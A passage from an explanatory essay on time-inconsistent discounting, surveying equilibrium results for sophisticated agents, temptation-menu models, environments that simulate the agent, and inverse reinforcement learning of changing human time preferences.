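The first self would most like to stay forever, which it values at 4.44. But the later selves are more patient and would start going back and forth, which lowers the value of staying now to 4.10. The first self values the third place at 4.33, so in equilibrium it moves there at once. Neither an agent with a constant discount factor of 0.1 nor one with a constant factor of 0.8 would make this move. The move is also worse for the later selves. At their factor of 0.8, the route through the third place is worth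 16 from the start, compared with 22.2 for going back and forth.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium policy exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations and the value still to come shrinks to zero over time. They stop all rewards after some date, solve the resulting finite game backwards from the end, and repeat this with later and later dates. Some sequence of these policies converges to an equilibrium of the original game, but the proof doesn't show how to find that equilibrium.

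Gan and colleagues give a proof that shows how to construct an equilibrium for agents whose discount factor approaches a limit. Any finite MDP has only finitely many discount factors at which two genuinely different policies tie for best. If the limit isn't one of them, the same policy is best for every self from some date T onwards. The designer can fix that policy from T onwards and work backwards to the present. If the limit is one of them, an approximate equilibrium still exists, in which no self can gain more than a chosen small amount by changing its action.

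Finding an exact equilibrium can take a very long time. Gan and colleagues prove that it is EXPTIME-hard to decide whether some equilibrium begins with a given action, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the length of the input. Fast algorithms can find an optimal policy when the discount factor is constant, but the equilibrium problem is hard even if the factor is constant up to a date T and then drops to 0.

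This result is less of an obstacle to modelling a person than it sounds. The proof depends on writing T in binary, so that about 30 digits can specify a date a billion steps away, while working backwards from that date takes at least a billion steps. If the length of the input grows in proportion to T, the problem is no longer hard. Ordinary planning with a fixed discount factor and a deadline written in binary is just as hard, and Gan and colleagues use this fact in their proof. For a person with some 30,000 days of life and a modest number of states, working backwards is feasible. The greater problem is that the designer would need to know every later self's discount factor in advance.

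### Random choices and several equilibria

Lattimore and Hutter's existence proof allows a policy to use the date and the whole history. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work showing that if the policy can depend only on the current state, an equilibrium without random choices may not exist, even with finitely many states.

One of their examples, slightly simplified, shows why. An agent loses 2 at every step until it leaves, and it loses 4 more when it leaves. It weights a reward t steps away by the average of 0.99ᵗ and 0.01ᵗ, so the next step counts for half and the weights then fall very slowly. If all later selves stay forever, the future is worth about −99 to the present self, so it accepts the loss of 4 and leaves. If the next self leaves, the future is worth only −3, so the present self stays and lets the next self take the loss.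 Neither "always stay" nor "always leave" is an equilibrium. If every self leaves with a probability of about one half, staying and leaving are equally good, and no self gains by changing.

To prove that an equilibrium exists in general, Cao and Wang first add a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choice over the actions. With the bonus, each self's best response gives every action some probability, with higher probabilities for better actions, and these probabilities change smoothly as the expected future changes. A standard theorem about smooth maps then shows that some policy is the best response to itself. As the bonus shrinks to zero, a sequence of these policies approaches an equilibrium of the original problem, though this equilibrium may still involve random choices. The result covers infinitely many states, rewards without an upper limit, and preferences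 that depend on the starting time and state.

A program may fail to find an equilibrium even when one has been proved to exist. Cao and Wang study an algorithm that, like that of Guo and colleagues, alternates between choosing the best response and re-estimating the future. When the agent discounts steeply enough, the algorithm converges quickly and the equilibrium with the bonus is unique. In the example with the option to leave, its estimate of the future jumps forever between about −3 and about −51, because each estimate leads to the policy that makes the other one correct. It never reaches the only equilibrium with the bonus, which is at about −4.

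If the policy may depend on the step number, the same example has equilibria without random choices. In one of them, a self leaves only if its step number is a multiple of three. Staying is worth −3.00 to a self one step before the next multiple of three and −3.94 to a self two steps before it. Both values are better than the −4 for leaving, so these selves stay. A self at a multiple of three would have to wait three more steps, which is worth −4.89, so it leaves. There are also equilibria in which the leaving steps are 1, 4, 7, ... or 2, 5, 8, ..., and the three equilibria differ in which self has to take the −4.

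Lattimore and Hutter find the same problem with the postponing agent. If its selves are sophisticated, the game has exactly two deterministic equilibria. In one, the agent cashes in at odd steps and gets 1/2 at the first step. In the other, it cashes in at even steps and gets 2/3 at the second. Both are better than the naive agent's 0, and the first self prefers the second equilibrium. But it gains from waiting at step 1 only if the second self then cashes in. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could select the better equilibrium because it moves first, but they find it surprising how little work there is on the general question of how selves settle on an equilibrium. They count this problem as another reason to use time-consistent discounts.

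A designer who tries to reproduce a sophisticated person's behaviour therefore needs to know more than the person's rewards, discount function and degree of foresight. Björk and Murgoci's extra reward also differs between equilibria. For the postponing agent, it penalises waiting at step 1 by 3/4 if the selves cash in at odd steps, but not at all if they cash in at even steps.

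## Do rewards that depend on the available options, or on the agent itself, get round the limit?

The environments considered so far respond only to what has happened. But waiting for the 12 may be harder when the 10 is within reach than when someone has locked it away, so we could let the reward depend on which options were available. We could go further and let the environment simulate the agent and respond to what it is going to do.

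### Paying for a smaller menu

Gul and Pesendorfer have a model of the first kind. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), they describe a person who wants a vegetarian lunch in the morning but will crave a hamburger at noon. In the morning the person chooses a restaurant, and at noon a dish from its menu. The person therefore ranks whole menus, and the value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

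where x and y each range over all the options in A. The function u is the value of an option when it is the only one on the menu, and v is the pull of temptation. At noon the person chooses the option with the highest u + v. If a different option on the menu is more tempting, the difference in v is the cost of self-control.

In the running example, let u(12) = 12, u(10) = 10, v(10) = 5 and v(12) = 0. With both options open, the person compares 10 + 5 = 15 with 12 + 0 = 12 on day 10 and takes the 10. The open menu is therefore worth 15 − 5 = 10. A lock that leaves only the 12 gives a menu worth 12, so on day 0 the person would pay up to 2 for it. (If we set u to the day-0 values of 0.909 and 1.000 instead, and v(10) to 0.5, the lock is worth 0.091, as it was to the sophisticated agent.)

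The formula also covers people who resist. If v(10) is 1, the person waits, because 12 is more than 10 + 1, but the open menu is worth only 12 − 1 = 11. This person would trade up to 1 for a lock, even though they would get the 12 without it. In general, the lock is worth v(10) or 2, whichever is smaller, and the person gives in once v(10) is above 2.

An environment can turn these values into rewards for an ordinary agent, because the history shows whether the agent bought the lock. With the lock, the 12 gives a reward of 12. Without it, taking the 10 gives 10 and waiting gives 12 − 5 = 7. The ordinary agent then buys the lock at any price below 2, and takes the 10 if it has no lock. (If options can disappear for other reasons, the observations must report this.)

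An ordinary agent given the day-10 values of 10 and 6 also takes the 10, but it values the lock wrongly. The lock replaces a reward of 10 with a reward of 6, so the agent would give up as much as 4 in reward to avoid it. Björk and Murgoci's extra reward can make the agent buy the lock, but the designer must first work out what every later self will do, whereas the menu formula needs only u and v.

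### What the menu rewards leave out

The menu rewards are ordinary history-dependent rewards, so the impossibility argument still applies to them. The table compares them with the original hyperbolic person when the lock costs nothing.

| Plan | Menu rewards, either day | Original person, day 0 | Original person, day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the lock and get the 12 | 12 | 1.000 | 6 |
| No lock, take the 10 | 10 | 0.909 | 10 |
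| No lock, wait for the 12 | 7 | 1.000 | 6 |

On day 0, the original person wants their later self to wait even without a lock. The menu rewards rank that plan last on both days. If the designer raised the plan's value from 7 to more than 10, the ordinary agent would have the same wish on day 0, but it would also wait on day 10. No consistent ranking can include both the wish to wait and the later choice not to.

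Gul and Pesendorfer don't try to preserve this wish. In their model the person's preferences never change, so "there is no dynamic inconsistency". They compare this to the economist Mark Machina's observation that some inconsistencies disappear if we redefine preferences over a larger set of outcomes. Here, "the 12, with the 10 in reach" and "the 12, with the 10 locked away" are different outcomes in the larger set.

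It is hard to tell from behaviour whether the lost wish was ever there. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that a person who always gives in to temptation makes the same choices as a sophisticated person whose selves disagree. Both buy the lock if they can, and take the 10 if they can't. The two models differ about whether the lock makes the person better off. If there are two selves, removing the 10 helps one and harms the other, but in the menu model the person has only one set of preferences and gains 2.

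### Can finer descriptions explain anything?

This method could explain any behaviour, a weakness it shares with the rewards for matching a person's policy. Suppose someone takes the 10 when the options are 10 and 12, but waits for the 12 when a 3 is also on offer. A modeller can always treat "the 12, when a 3 was on offer" as a separate outcome and give it a high value.

But the menu formula can't explain this person, because it uses the same u + v for every menu. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that the formula fits a ranking of menus exactly when the ranking satisfies four axioms. Three adapt the usual conditions of expected utility. The fourth, Set Betweenness, requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. They derive it from two assumptions, that an option the person doesn't choose can never make them better off and that only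 the most tempting option does harm.

A person could rank three menus (only the 12, only the 10, or both) in 13 ways, counting ties. Set Betweenness allows seven of these. It rules out anyone who strictly prefers the menu with both to each of the others, perhaps to keep their options open. It also rules out anyone who likes that menu least, perhaps because they would feel guilty about taking the 10 when they could have waited.

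Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, tested this with 120 subjects. They had to watch a number that changed every second for about 45 minutes, and could earn $2 each time they reported it correctly, up to five times. They were tempted with a strange personal story written by someone else in the room, which they could read by giving up the payment for one report. Before the task, subjects ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a free choice during the task. Half the time, Toussaert gave subjects the free choice whatever their ranking, which showed how people who wanted the restriction behaved without it.

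The most common ranking, given by 43 subjects (36%), put no access first, free choice second and guaranteed access last. This is the ranking of someone who expects to resist but finds resisting hard. Random rankings would have produced it 8% of the time. Of these 43 people, 25 were willing to give up money or spend extra time on the task to have no access instead of a free choice. All but one of those who faced the choice resisted reading the story.

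The same ranking could have another cause. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of giving in to the 10 and otherwise feels no temptation. The open menu is then worth 11 to them, the same as for the person with v(10) = 1 who always waits. Toussaert therefore also asked subjects what they expected to do, and almost everyone with this ranking expected to resist.

Only 2.5% of subjects ranked the options like the person in the running example, who values the free choice no more than being forced to take the tempting option. This doesn't show that such people are rare in general, since a story from a stranger may be fairly easy to resist, and a naive person wouldn't ask for a restriction.

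At least 49 subjects (41%) gave rankings that violate Set Betweenness. Random rankings would have violated it 46% of the time, so the axiom describes the whole group poorly. The 41% may be too high, because 19 of these subjects ranked the free choice first but wouldn't pay even the lowest price for it, so they may have been indifferent. Still, the experiment was a test the axiom could clearly fail, which counters the charge that the model can explain anything.

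In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue that Set Betweenness also excludes plausible kinds of temptation, and propose weaker axioms. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves mention that temptations might add up, so that a larger menu is worse than either of its parts. Relaxing Set Betweenness lets the model fit more people but makes it easier to fit behaviour that has nothing to do with temptation.

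### Environments that simulate the agent

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, study a more radical change, in which the environment receives the agent itself as an input as well as the history. These extended environments can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in other situations.

In one of their examples, called Tempting Button, the agent sees a button on 25% of turns. It gets a reward of 1 for pushing the button and −1 for leaving it alone. On the other turns, the agent's action doesn't affect its reward. Instead, the environment simulates the agent to check whether it would push a button if there were one, and gives −1 if it would and 1 if it wouldn't. An agent that always pushes averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, while one that never pushes averages 0.5.

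Four standard RL programs all did badly over 100,000 steps. Their average rewards per turn were −0.45 for Q-learning, −0.47 for DQN, −0.50 for A2C and −0.24 for PPO. An agent that pushed the button at random half the time would have averaged 0. The programs' experience included the immediate reward for pushing the button, but no information that the losses on other turns came from their own tendency to push.

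In a second experiment, Alexander and colleagues added a "reality check" to DQN and PPO. An agent with this check looks for actions in its history that it would never have taken. If it finds one, it repeats a single fixed action from then on. The check changes nothing in an ordinary environment, where such histories never occur. It improved results on a pole-balancing task that also penalised the agent for acting differently from how it would have acted if all its past rewards had been 0. The check works by making the simulated agent's behaviour so simple that the environment becomes easy to predict. Because the programmers built it in, the improvement is weak evidence that RL programs can learn about themselves.

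Tempting Button also shows how an agent's preferences can reverse without discounting. Before a button appears, the agent's best policy is never to push it. Once the button is there, pushing it gives a reward of 1 instead of −1. The impossibility argument assumed that two policies that act the same way before a choice also earn the same rewards before it. This assumption can fail in an extended environment, which can reward the agent early for a choice it will make later.

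### A correction based on the agent's own future

This makes it possible to absorb the discount completely, at least in simple cases. The construction here is an inference from the definitions and not a result of Alexander and colleagues. Let V_t be the value that the self on day t gives to everything from that day on, if the agent follows its actual policy. On each day, the extended environment simulates the agent's future choices, calculates V_t and V_(t+1), and gives the reward

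V_t − V_(t+1),

using the expected value of V_(t+1) if chance plays a part. When the rewards from day t onwards are added up, all the later terms cancel and only V_t remains, provided the value still to come ends at zero. An agent that simply adds up its rewards therefore values its policy on every day exactly as that day's self does.

This is Björk and Murgoci's corrected reward, except that it uses the agent's actual policy instead of an equilibrium found in advance. On day 9 of the running example, the person values the 10 at 5 and the 12 at 4. On day 10, the person values them at 10 and 6.

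| | Agent that will take the 10 | Agent that will wait |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on day 9 | 5 − 10 = −5 | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| Total for days 0 to 9 | −9.091 | −5.000 |
| Total from day 10 on | 10 | 6 |
| Total from day 0 on | 0.909 | 1.000 |

On day 0 the ordinary agent prefers waiting, and on day 10 it prefers the 10, by the same margins as the person. An environment fixed before the agent is chosen can't produce these preferences, because both agents have the same history until day 10 and it would have to give them the same reward on day 9. In the extended environment, an agent that would otherwise take the 10 also buys a lock that costs 0.05, as the sophisticated person did, and the designer doesn't have to calculate anything new.

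But the ordinary agent now has the person's conflict as well as their preferences. If it commits to a policy on day 0, it waits and gets 1.000. If it decides again on day 10, it takes the 10 and gets 0.909 in total. The designer again has to specify whether the agent is resolute, naive or sophisticated, even though the agent doesn't discount.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that learn the value of each action when the environment depends on the agent's policy. It proves that such a program can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose actions are all optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Taking the 10 is ratifiable here, but waiting isn't, because on day 10 an agent that planned to wait would gain 4 by taking the 10. This suggests that such a program would behave like the sophisticated person,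 if it settled at all. The paper also shows that a ratifiable policy always exists, but that in some environments the program normally can't settle on it.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites these results as a reason to evaluate whole policies more directly. In the running example, an agent that chose a whole policy on day 0 and kept to it would wait.

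### When the agent can see the prediction

The table assumes that the agent's choice on day 10 doesn't depend on the corrected rewards. But those rewards are part of the history, so the agent can use them to work out what the environment has predicted. Suppose a contrary agent takes the 10 if its day-9 reward was −2, and waits if it was −5. The environment can't give this agent a correct reward on day 9, because −2 is correct only for an agent that will wait, and −5 only for one that will take the 10.

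An agreeable agent, which waits after −2 and takes the 10 after −5, causes the opposite problem. Both rewards are correct, so the environment has to give one of them, and whichever it gives determines what the agent does. The definition of an extended environment doesn't prevent this. The environment can compute what the agent would do after any given history, but here the history includes the reward that the environment has not yet computed.

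Computer scientists have a theoretical device for such loops, called a reflective oracle. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* to let players predict each other and to let an agent predict its own policy. The oracle selects a set of predictions, which can be probabilities, that are consistent with the behaviour they lead to. For the contrary agent, the environment could toss a coin to choose a reward of −2 or −5. Before the toss, it would be correct to predict that the agent waits with probability 1/2, but whichever reward the agent receives is still wrong for what it does next.

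The oracle doesn't make the calculation practical. Wyeth and colleagues show that their results are limit-computable, which means a program can get ever closer to the right answer but can't tell how close it is. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers a version of AIXI, Hutter's idealised general agent, that uses these oracles, and identifies the agent's unlimited need for computation as its main weakness.

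It may also not be enough for an agent to predict its own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses Self-AIXI, a variant that has beliefs about its own policy but doesn't treat itself as part of the environment. Such an agent could predict that it would push a button and still not work out why it loses reward on turns when there is no button.

Even without loops, simulation can take a lot of computation. If each day can bring one of two observations, looking ten days ahead means simulating the agent in 1,024 possible futures. If the agent learns as it goes, the environment also has to train a copy of it in each one. Alexander and colleagues reduce the computation in some of their environments by training a single copy alongside the real agent. This requires identically trained copies to act identically, and it doesn't work for every environment. In one that simulates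 what the agent would do if its history ran backwards, each step apparently requires training a new copy from scratch.

Simulating the agent also doesn't determine which equilibrium it will follow. In Lattimore and Hutter's example of the growing reward, sophisticated selves can collect the reward at odd steps or at even steps. An extended environment can calculate the right rewards for whichever of these policies the agent has. But if the person being modelled collects at even steps, those rewards don't stop an ordinary agent from learning to collect at odd steps.

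## Can an AI system infer changing time preferences from what a person does?

So far the designer has known the person's rewards and discount function, but an AI system meant to help someone usually has to infer what they want from what they do. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. An IRL program starts with an assumed rule for how people turn rewards into actions, then searches for rewards that would produce the observed actions under that rule. In most IRL programs, the rule includes exponential discounting.

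### Misreading the running example

Suppose an IRL program assumes exponential discounting with g = 0.9. It is given the day-10 reward's value, 10, but has to infer the day-11 reward's value, r. When the person takes the 10 on day 10, the program infers that 0.9·r is less than 10, so r is below 11.1, but the true value is 12. The program also wrongly predicts that on day 0 the person preferred the 10.

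Suppose the person accepts a free lock on day 0 that removes the option of taking the 10. An exponential discounter would accept it only if the later reward were at least as good, so the program infers that r is at least 11.1. If the person accepts the lock on one occasion and takes the 10 on another, when no lock was on offer, only r = 11.1 fits both choices. If the lock costs anything, no value of r explains buying it, because an exponential discounter never gains by giving up an option. The program then has to treat the purchase as a mistake or infer that the person values the lock itself.

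Changing the form of the discount function isn't enough to fix this. Taking the 10 shows only that r times the weight for a one-day delay is less than 10. Many combinations of r and that weight satisfy this condition, and they give different predictions for day 0.

| Value of the later reward | Discount | Value of waiting, on day 10 | Ranking on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | hyperbolic, k = 1 | 6 | later reward first |
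| 19 | hyperbolic, k = 1 | 9.5 | later reward first |
| 12 | exponential, g = 0.8 | 9.6 | 10 first |
| 11 | exponential, g = 0.9 | 9.9 | 10 first |
| 8 | none | 8 | 10 first |

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) treats the problem as a comparison of two rates. Waiting is better as long as the reward grows faster than the discount reduces it, so slower growth has the same effect on behaviour as faster discounting. A reward that grows from 10 to 12 in a day has a growth rate of 0.182 per day (the natural logarithm of 1.2). A person who takes the 10 either discounts at a higher rate than that or expects the reward to grow less.

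*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) proposed inferring people's biases together with their preferences. Its model of planning allows a person to have false beliefs and to discount hyperbolically, either naively or with foresight. Bayes' rule then gives the combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases that best explain the person's choices. In one example, someone walks through a neighbourhood to find a place to eat. If they stop at a doughnut shop on the way to a vegetarian café, they may like doughnuts best, or they may have given in to temptation. If they take a longer route that avoids the shop, temptation is a more likely explanation than a preference for doughnuts.

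Evans and colleagues also asked people to interpret choices of this kind. Like the model, people explained some of the choices by systematic departures from optimal behaviour. This supports the model as an account of how people understand each other, but it doesn't show that the inferred preferences are correct, because the walker is imaginary and there are no known true preferences to compare them with.

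In the running example, a program of this kind couldn't choose between the rows of the table after seeing the person take the 10. If the person also paid for a lock, only the two hyperbolic rows would remain.

### What behaviour reveals when the discount is known

Skalse and Abate ask how much an observer could learn about a person's rewards with unlimited data. They make the generous assumption that the observer knows the environment, the discount function, how noisy the person's choices are, and whether the person is resolute, naive or sophisticated. They also assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, which keeps the total reward finite under hyperbolic discounting.

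In their model, a person chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the value of the action and a larger β means fewer mistakes. Each kind of agent calculates Q differently:

- A resolute agent adds the reward for the action to the value of the best possible future, with all weights counted from the start of the episode. Its Q-values depend on the time as well as the state.
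- A naive agent also assumes the best possible future, but counts the weights from the present.
- A sophisticated agent counts the weights from the present too, but uses the future that its later selves will actually choose.

Sophisticated agents can have several equilibrium policies with different Q-values, and choosing at random between two of these policies may not give another equilibrium. Skalse and Abate therefore define sophisticated agents using the policy that chooses with equal probability among equally good actions, and prove that exactly one such policy exists in every episodic MDP.

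How often a person chooses each action in a state reveals the differences between the Q-values, but not their overall level. In the running example, the person on day 10 assigns a value of 10 to taking the 10 and a value of 6 to waiting. With β = 0.5, they take the 10 about 88% of the time, and an observer can infer the difference of 4 from that percentage. Adding the same amount to both values would not change the percentage.

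Skalse and Abate prove that, for naive and sophisticated agents, two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if, in each state, their Q-values differ by an amount that is the same for every action. Observing behaviour therefore leaves only these amounts unknown. For any choice of them, working backwards from the end of the episode gives a reward function that fits. For resolute agents, they leave the exact description open, because the policy may depend on time.

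This doesn't prevent the observer from predicting what the same person will do in the same situation, but it makes it harder to work out what would be best under a different discount. Let x be the value of the earlier reward and y the value of the later one. The observer with k = 1 learns only that x − y/2 = 4. The true values, x = 10 and y = 12, satisfy this equation, but so do x = 6 and y = 4. An agent with no discount would wait in the first case and take the earlier reward in the second. If the agent gave a one-day delay the weight 1/2, as the person does, it would take the earlier reward in both cases, so the ambiguity wouldn't matter.

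Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for all three kinds of agent. The result covers nearly every episodic environment, since it requires only that some action affects which state comes next. Whatever the true rewards are, some other reward function produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting with factor γ, unless the person's own weight for a one-step delay equals γ. If two discount functions give the same weight to a one-step delay but differ for longer delays, the problem arises in some environments but not necessarily in most. So even an observer who knows exactly how someone discounts may be unable to calculate what that person would want if they were more patient.

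The theorem shows that a misleading reward function exists, but it doesn't show that an IRL program will choose it. Outside knowledge can rule it out. For instance, if both rewards are sums of money, the observer can reject the values 6 and 4 because the later sum is larger. A second environment can also help. Suppose the observer also sees the person choose between the earlier reward on day 10 and the later one on day 12. The choice frequencies imply that x − y/3 = 6. Together with x − y/2 = 4, this gives x = 10 and y = 12. The calculation assumes that waiting carries no penalty and that the person values the later reward equally on either day.

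### Recovering the discount when the rewards are known

Schultheis and colleagues assume the rewards are known and infer the discount function from when a person switches from one action to another. At the moment of switching, the two actions must be equally good.

In the earlier example of a hidden hazard, a person who is offered 10 now or 12 tomorrow every day takes the 10 at first and later starts to wait. If the switch comes on day s, then

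10 = 12 · (1 + ks) / (1 + k(s + 1)), which gives k = 1/(5 − s).

Someone who switches on day 4 has k = 1, and someone who switches on day 3 has k = 0.5. An observer who misjudged the value of the later reward would infer the wrong k, since a value of 11.67 with k = 0.5 also produces a switch on day 4.

Most problems have no such formula. Schultheis and colleagues therefore use a neural network to calculate the value of each action, and adjust the two parameters of a hyperbola-like curve until the actions before and after each observed switch are as close in value as possible. They tested this without human data, on their simulated investment problem and on moving a point along a line, adding some noise to the switching times. In both, the difference in value was small near the true parameters, and the calculated adjustments mostly pointed towards them.

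The method also assumes an agent that never disagrees with its earlier plans, so it can't fit the person in the running example. Some parameter values predict that the person takes the 10 on day 10, but those values also predict that the person already prefers the 10 on day 0.

A person may also take the 10 because they don't look far enough ahead to consider the 12. Such a person would take the 10 even if the later reward were 1,000, while an exponential discounter with g = 0.5 would wait for anything above 20. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, prove that limited foresight is not just a steeper exponential discount. In their proof, a planner who adds up rewards over h steps and ignores the rest gives every reward from step h onwards a weight of 0. An exponential discount with a factor above 0 gives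 every future step a positive weight, so no choice of factor or scale can make the two sets of weights equal.

Their program still takes some account of the distant future. It learns one reward function for each person and several policies. Each policy explicitly adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything after that. Another network sets each policy's weight in each situation. Kim and colleagues note that if the estimates were exact, the number of steps wouldn't change an action's expected value. So the proof applies to the weights on explicitly counted rewards, and the inferred depth partly measures how much a policy relies on imperfect estimates.

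They tested the program on 52 people who crossed simulated roads and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. The table gives the share of actions that each method predicted correctly in episodes it hadn't been trained on.

| Method | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL with unlimited foresight | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| Several depths, mixed in fixed proportions within an episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
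| Several depths, with proportions that depend on the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

Letting foresight vary with the situation improved predictions of participants' actions on both tasks, but simply copying the participants predicted their actions better still. The links between inferred planning depth and personality also differed between tasks. More impulsive participants tended to plan further ahead on the highway task. On the road-crossing task, they tended to plan less far ahead near a vehicle, although this result wasn't statistically significant. Kim and colleagues describe the learned reward as a summary of each participant within one task and don't claim that it is the person's true reward.

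### When an approximate discount is good enough

An AI system that only has to decide when to help someone may not need to infer their exact discount function. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) studies an app that encourages a person to reach a distant goal, such as keeping up physical therapy. The person discounts hyperbolically and may settle for a nearer, smaller reward. At each step the app can do nothing or send a reminder, which lowers the person's k for that step only. In the running example, a reminder on day 10 would work if it brought k below 0.2, because the 12 would then be worth more than 10.

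Planning with hyperbolic discounting is slow, so Moore and colleagues look for an exponential factor to use in its place. They treat a missed reminder as worse than an unnecessary one, so the exponential model must predict that the person will settle for the smaller reward whenever the real person would. The hardest case is a smaller reward that is available at once and a goal one step further away. The hyperbolic person multiplies the goal's value by 1/(1+k), so the exponential factor can be no higher than that. When both rewards are further away, the person discounts the extra step less, and the same factor is more cautious than it needs to be. A higher factor means fewer unnecessary reminders, so they choose

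γ = 1/(1+k).

Another common substitute, e^(−k), is always lower, so it leads to more unnecessary reminders. The guarantee that the app never misses a necessary reminder assumes that actions have predictable effects, that effort on the way to the goal carries no penalty, and that the app plans as though a reminder removed all discounting.

With k = 1, the substitute factor is 0.5. On day 10, it gives waiting for the 12 a value of 6, the same as the person does. On day 0, it ranks the 10 first, although the person then prefers to wait. The substitute therefore correctly predicts the person's eventual choice, but not the change in preference that precedes it.

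Moore and colleagues compared the two approaches in 1,000 small random environments with simulated people whose k ranged from 0.1 to 5. When the app had to learn how the environment worked, the exponential substitute earned more reward than a hyperbolic model that knew the person's true k. The hyperbolic model predicted the person's values more accurately, but its errors more often led the app to withhold a needed reminder. When the app already knew how the environment worked, the hyperbolic model did about as well as an app with complete information.

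The experiment's design favoured sending reminders. The app received a reward of 1 when the person reached the goal, −1 when the person settled for the smaller reward, and only −0.1 for each reminder. Every episode also began in a situation where a reminder was needed. Sending a reminder at every step still did badly, because most of those reminders were unnecessary. The exponential version assumed that reminders were as effective as possible, while the hyperbolic version used their true effect, so some of the difference between their results may be due to this assumption rather than the discount function.

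When the goal was far away, the fixed factor described the person's behaviour less well, and its advantage over a factor learned from that behaviour shrank. For people with a low k, the e^(−k) rule did slightly better. With a factor 0.2 higher than the recommended one, the system missed more of the reminders that were needed. All the fixed factors based on k require an estimate of k, which Moore and colleagues suggest getting from a questionnaire.

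Their formal model also leaves out preference reversals and any way for people to commit themselves in advance. The results therefore support using a simple discount to time reminders towards a goal the designer has already chosen. A system that must find out whether a person's earlier and later wishes conflict would need more than this one number.

### Does a reversal show that a preference changed?

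Even a correct record of what someone chose, and when, can have several explanations. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, tested individuals separately for stationarity, time invariance and time consistency, the three properties that Millner and Heal distinguished for groups. Suppose we ask the person in the running example three questions:

- Question A, on day 0: 10 on day 10, or 12 on day 11?
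- Question B, on day 0: 10 today, or 12 tomorrow?
- Question C, on day 10: 10 today, or 12 tomorrow?

Stationarity requires the same answer to A and B, time invariance the same answer to B and C, and time consistency the same answer to A and C.

| Person | A | B | C | Which properties hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 12 | 10 | 10 | time invariance only |
| Exponential, with g falling from 0.9 to 0.8 by day 10 | 12 | 12 | 10 | stationarity only |
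| Hidden hazard, average rate 1 | 12 | 10 | 12 | time consistency only |
| Exponential, g = 0.9 | 12 | 12 | 12 | all three |

The survey across 61 countries compared only answers like those to A and B. That comparison can't distinguish the hyperbolic person from someone who responds sensibly to a hidden hazard and never changes their mind. It also makes the person whose discount factor falls look consistent.

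Halevy's results show that these mix-ups are common. At least half of his subjects were time-consistent, but only three quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the time-inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences, like the second person in the table. Their reversals came from something that changed between the two occasions, not from a fixed present bias. According to the instructions in Halevy's *Supplement to “Time Consistency”* (2015), subjects chose between $100 now and a smaller or larger payment in a week, so the findings concern money and short delays.

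A person's choice can change without a change in their discount function. Someone who has an unexpected expense on day 10 may take the 10 because they need cash that day. *Be patient when measuring Hyperbolic Discounting* (Janssens, Kramer and Swart, 2017) examined all three properties in a field experiment, where such changes in circumstances are harder to rule out than in a laboratory. An AI system that sees only the choices could mistake a shortage of money for a change in patience.

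Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that someone who doesn't discount at all can behave like a hyperbolic discounter. In their model, people don't know exactly how good a future reward will be. They imagine it, which gives an unbiased estimate that gets noisier with delay, and combine this estimate with what they know about similar rewards in general.

Suppose rewards of this kind have an average value of m and a variance of v, and the estimate of a reward t days away has a noise variance of n·t. Bayes' rule gives the estimate the weight

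v / (v + n·t) = 1 / (1 + kt), with k = n/v,

and gives m the rest. If m is 0, the person's average forecast of a reward is its true value multiplied by 1/(1 + kt), which is exactly the hyperbolic formula. Here k measures how hard it is to forecast the reward and has nothing to do with impatience.

With k = 1, the person's average forecasts equal the hyperbolic person's values on both days. On day 10, they know that the earlier reward is worth 10 to them, but on average they forecast only 6 for the later one. Individual choices vary because each forecast is noisy. If v is 100, Gabaix and Laibson's formula for choice probabilities implies that about 51% of such people would choose the 12 on day 0, and about 79% would choose the 10 on day 10, although none of them cares less about day 11 than about day 10.

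Gabaix and Laibson then imagine a "confused social scientist" who knows the true value of every reward and sees how often people choose each one, but assumes that people discount. They prove that the scientist would infer the hyperbolic function, and that the resulting model would predict the choice frequencies exactly. An IRL program built on the same assumption would make the same error, and more data of the same kind wouldn't correct it.

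The distinction affects what we can conclude about the person from the inferred discount. Gabaix and Laibson argue that a discount caused by poor forecasts is not evidence of what the person wants, because it would disappear if the person knew enough about the future. They accept that true discounting and present bias also exist. Their account seems more plausible for some rewards than for others. A person can easily misjudge how much a holiday or a qualification will be worth, but it is harder to see why they would be so unsure about the value of a stated sum of money one day later.

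### Observations that separate the explanations

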